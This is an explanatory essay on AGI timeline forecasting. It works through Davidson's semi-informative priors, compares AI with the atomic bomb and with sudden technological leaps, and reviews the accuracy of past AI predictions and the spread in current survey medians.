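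Developers have already passed Davidson's lowest forecast of spending on computing power. His conservative case had them spending $100 million on the largest training run by 2036, and Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that. His central estimate assumed $1 billion and his aggressive one $100 billion. In his method, faster growth in spending means more attempts and a higher chance of success. But this matters much less than the first-year chance, which nobody can measure and which Davidson says reasonable people could put three times higher or lower.

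### A worked example

The calendar-year version is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose the first-year chance is 1/m and n years have passed without success. The chance for the next year is then 1/(m + n), so the chance of another failure is (m + n − 1)/(m + n). When the forecaster multiplies this by the matching fractions for later years, nearly everything cancels, and the chance of success within k years is:

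k / (m + n − 1 + k)

With m at 300, 64 failed years up to 2020 and 16 years to go, the formula gives 16/379, or 4.2%, which matches Davidson's result for 2036. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (Epoch AI, 2022), a popular guide to his method, mistakenly gives that 4% as his first-year chance. A first-year chance of 4% would have produced 15% for 2036.

The same formula also applies to the bomb. It gives an even chance of success within m − 1 years. The Americans took six and a half years from the discovery of fission to Hiroshima, so m = 7 describes a technology about as hard as the bomb turned out to be. The table gives the chance of AGI in the ten years from 2026 for several values of m and three starting dates: 1956, when the field got its name; 2012, when researchers began turning to deep learning; and 2020, when OpenAI announced GPT-3.

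| First-year chance | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 | Counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 7 (like the bomb) | 12% | 33% | 45% |
| 1 in 50 | 7.8% | 14% | 15% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% | 8.1% | 8.7% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The forecasts in the table range from about 1% to 45%, and the only evidence about AI they use is that it has not yet reached AGI. The starting date matters a great deal for someone who expected AGI to be like the bomb. Counting from 1956, they would have given a 92% chance of AGI by 2026, so they should now doubt the comparison. Someone who expected AGI to take centuries would not have been surprised by 70 years of failure, so the starting date hardly changes their forecast.

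A forecaster can also calculate the size of that doubt. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 thought m = 7 and m = 300 equally likely. The chance of seventy years without AGI was 8% if m = 7 and 81% if m = 300, so the forecaster should now be about 91% confident that m = 300 and AI is the harder kind of problem. Weighting the two cases accordingly gives about a 3.4% chance of AGI in the next ten years. A forecaster who began in 2020 with the same even split has seen only six years of failure, so they would still give m = 7, the bomb-like rate, a weight of about a third and put the chance of AGI in the next ten years at about 17%.

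Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether to count the years before 2020. Davidson's test is whether failure before a given date tells us much about the chance of success after it. Starting in 2020 is defensible because earlier researchers lacked the computing power to try what developers try now. In Levin and Maas's terms, AI would have reached its runway then. But people choose 2020 because AI has improved so much since, which brings in the evidence that the method was meant to leave out. They could also move the date later, deciding in 2036 that the real work began in 2030, so anyone who starts the count in 2020 should say now what they will conclude if there is no AGI by 2036.

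### Whether progress could be sudden

The bomb is also a famous case of a technology that leapt ahead all at once. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology to improve AI forecasts, searched for such leaps and measured each in years of progress at the earlier rate. By 2020 the group had found only ten that clearly exceeded a century on some measure. One was the first nuclear weapons, which increased explosive power for a given weight by the equivalent of several thousand years of progress.

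The size of that figure is easy to explain. Gunpowder was about a thousand years old by the 1940s, and the best chemical explosives were still only three to four times as powerful by weight. The Hiroshima bomb weighed about 4.4 tonnes and exploded with the force of about 13,000 tons of TNT, roughly 3,000 times its own weight.

Even ten may overstate how common such leaps are, since the group chose to study technologies that people had suggested as likely examples. A forecaster should therefore not expect a leap of this size in AI without a specific reason. The bomb's leap had a specific physical cause, because nuclear weapons release the energy inside the nucleus, which is far greater than the energy chemical explosives release by rearranging atoms. Training a larger version of an existing model involves no change of that kind, though a new way of learning might.

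The size of the leap also depended on what people measured. AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive energy per dollar, although its evidence on this was weak. The bomb was a much smaller advance in the ability to destroy a city, since American bombers had killed perhaps 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single night in March 1945 with ordinary incendiaries. The choice of measure matters for AI too. GPT-6 Astra leapt ahead on ARC-AGI-3 but at first made no gain on Artificial Analysis's broader index.

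Gradual work can also produce a result that looks sudden. Scientists took six and a half years to get from the discovery of fission to a bomb, and people inside the project saw it coming. It looked like a leap to everyone else because the project was secret and an unfinished bomb does nothing. AI companies sell products they are still developing, so a surprise on that scale is less likely unless a laboratory keeps its best models to itself for a long time.

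### How AI forecasts have fared

Early AI forecasters were mostly too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. Muehlhauser describes several forecasts by the mathematician I. J. Good, who guessed in 1962 that machines able to improve themselves explosively would arrive in 1978. By 1970 Good was predicting an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years.

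Muehlhauser also found that people exaggerate how bad these forecasts were. In the most extreme one, Marvin Minsky supposedly promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The quote comes from a 1970 magazine article full of errors, and Minsky denied having said it. McCarthy was more cautious, giving a range of five to 500 years. The earliest source Muehlhauser could find for McCarthy's remark about Einsteins and the Manhattan Project is a 1977 article, in which McCarthy adds that "you want the Einsteins first".

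After the disappointments of the 1970s, few experts said that human-level AI might arrive soon. More recently, forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress rather than overestimate it. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict the best AI score on MATH, a test of competition math problems, as of June 2022. They expected about 13%, and the result was 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Models from two companies reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute wrote in 2026 that recent test results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

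These results concern tests, which models have often mastered well before they could do the related jobs, so the results do not show that forecasts of AGI are too late. People who predicted AGI within a year or two have also been wrong. In April 2024 Elon Musk expected AI smarter than the smartest human within two years, and that deadline passed without much sign of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by people, concludes that the field has too few settled forecasts to tell whose probabilities to trust. A forecaster who was right about a mathematics contest may have no special skill at predicting when AI will run a company.

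### How far forecasters disagree

Current estimates of when AGI will arrive still differ by decades. The table gives the median date from several groups. Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

| Forecasters | What they were predicting | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which passes a set of tests | August 2028 |
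| Metaculus, July 2026 | A general AI that can also control a robot | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, 2026 | AI that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Machines that can do every occupation | 2116 |

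The institute's experts gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Their chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly half that, or 40%, so 2050 is not quite their even-odds date. But 40% is far above the 11% that Epoch AI gets from Davidson's method for the same year. Most of the difference is presumably because the experts know things about AI that Davidson's imaginary isolated person does not.

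Part of the spread in dates comes from definitions. Metaculus forecasters put four years between their two kinds of general AI, and the harder kind must manage physical tasks such as assembling a model car. The institute's definition leaves out physical work, yet its experts gave a date 18 years later than Metaculus did for a system with robotic skills. The institute's standard is harder in another way, because the AI must beat nearly all professionals in every occupation the definition covers. None of these surveys gave all the groups the same definition, so nobody can calculate from them how many of the 18 years are due to wording.

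AI researchers gave answers 69 years apart to what seem to be two versions of nearly the same question. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that outperforms people at every task should be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation also requires companies to adopt the technology, but the survey told respondents to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. Sarma and colleagues also report that even for a single definition, how a survey frames its question can move the median by ten to 15 years. Part of the apparent disagreement between groups may therefore be noise that would appear if the same people answered twice.

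Yet people also disagree when they answer the same question. Sarma and colleagues observe that researchers with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often predict very different dates. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when machines would reach the intelligence of an adult human. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years and 42% said it would take more than 50.
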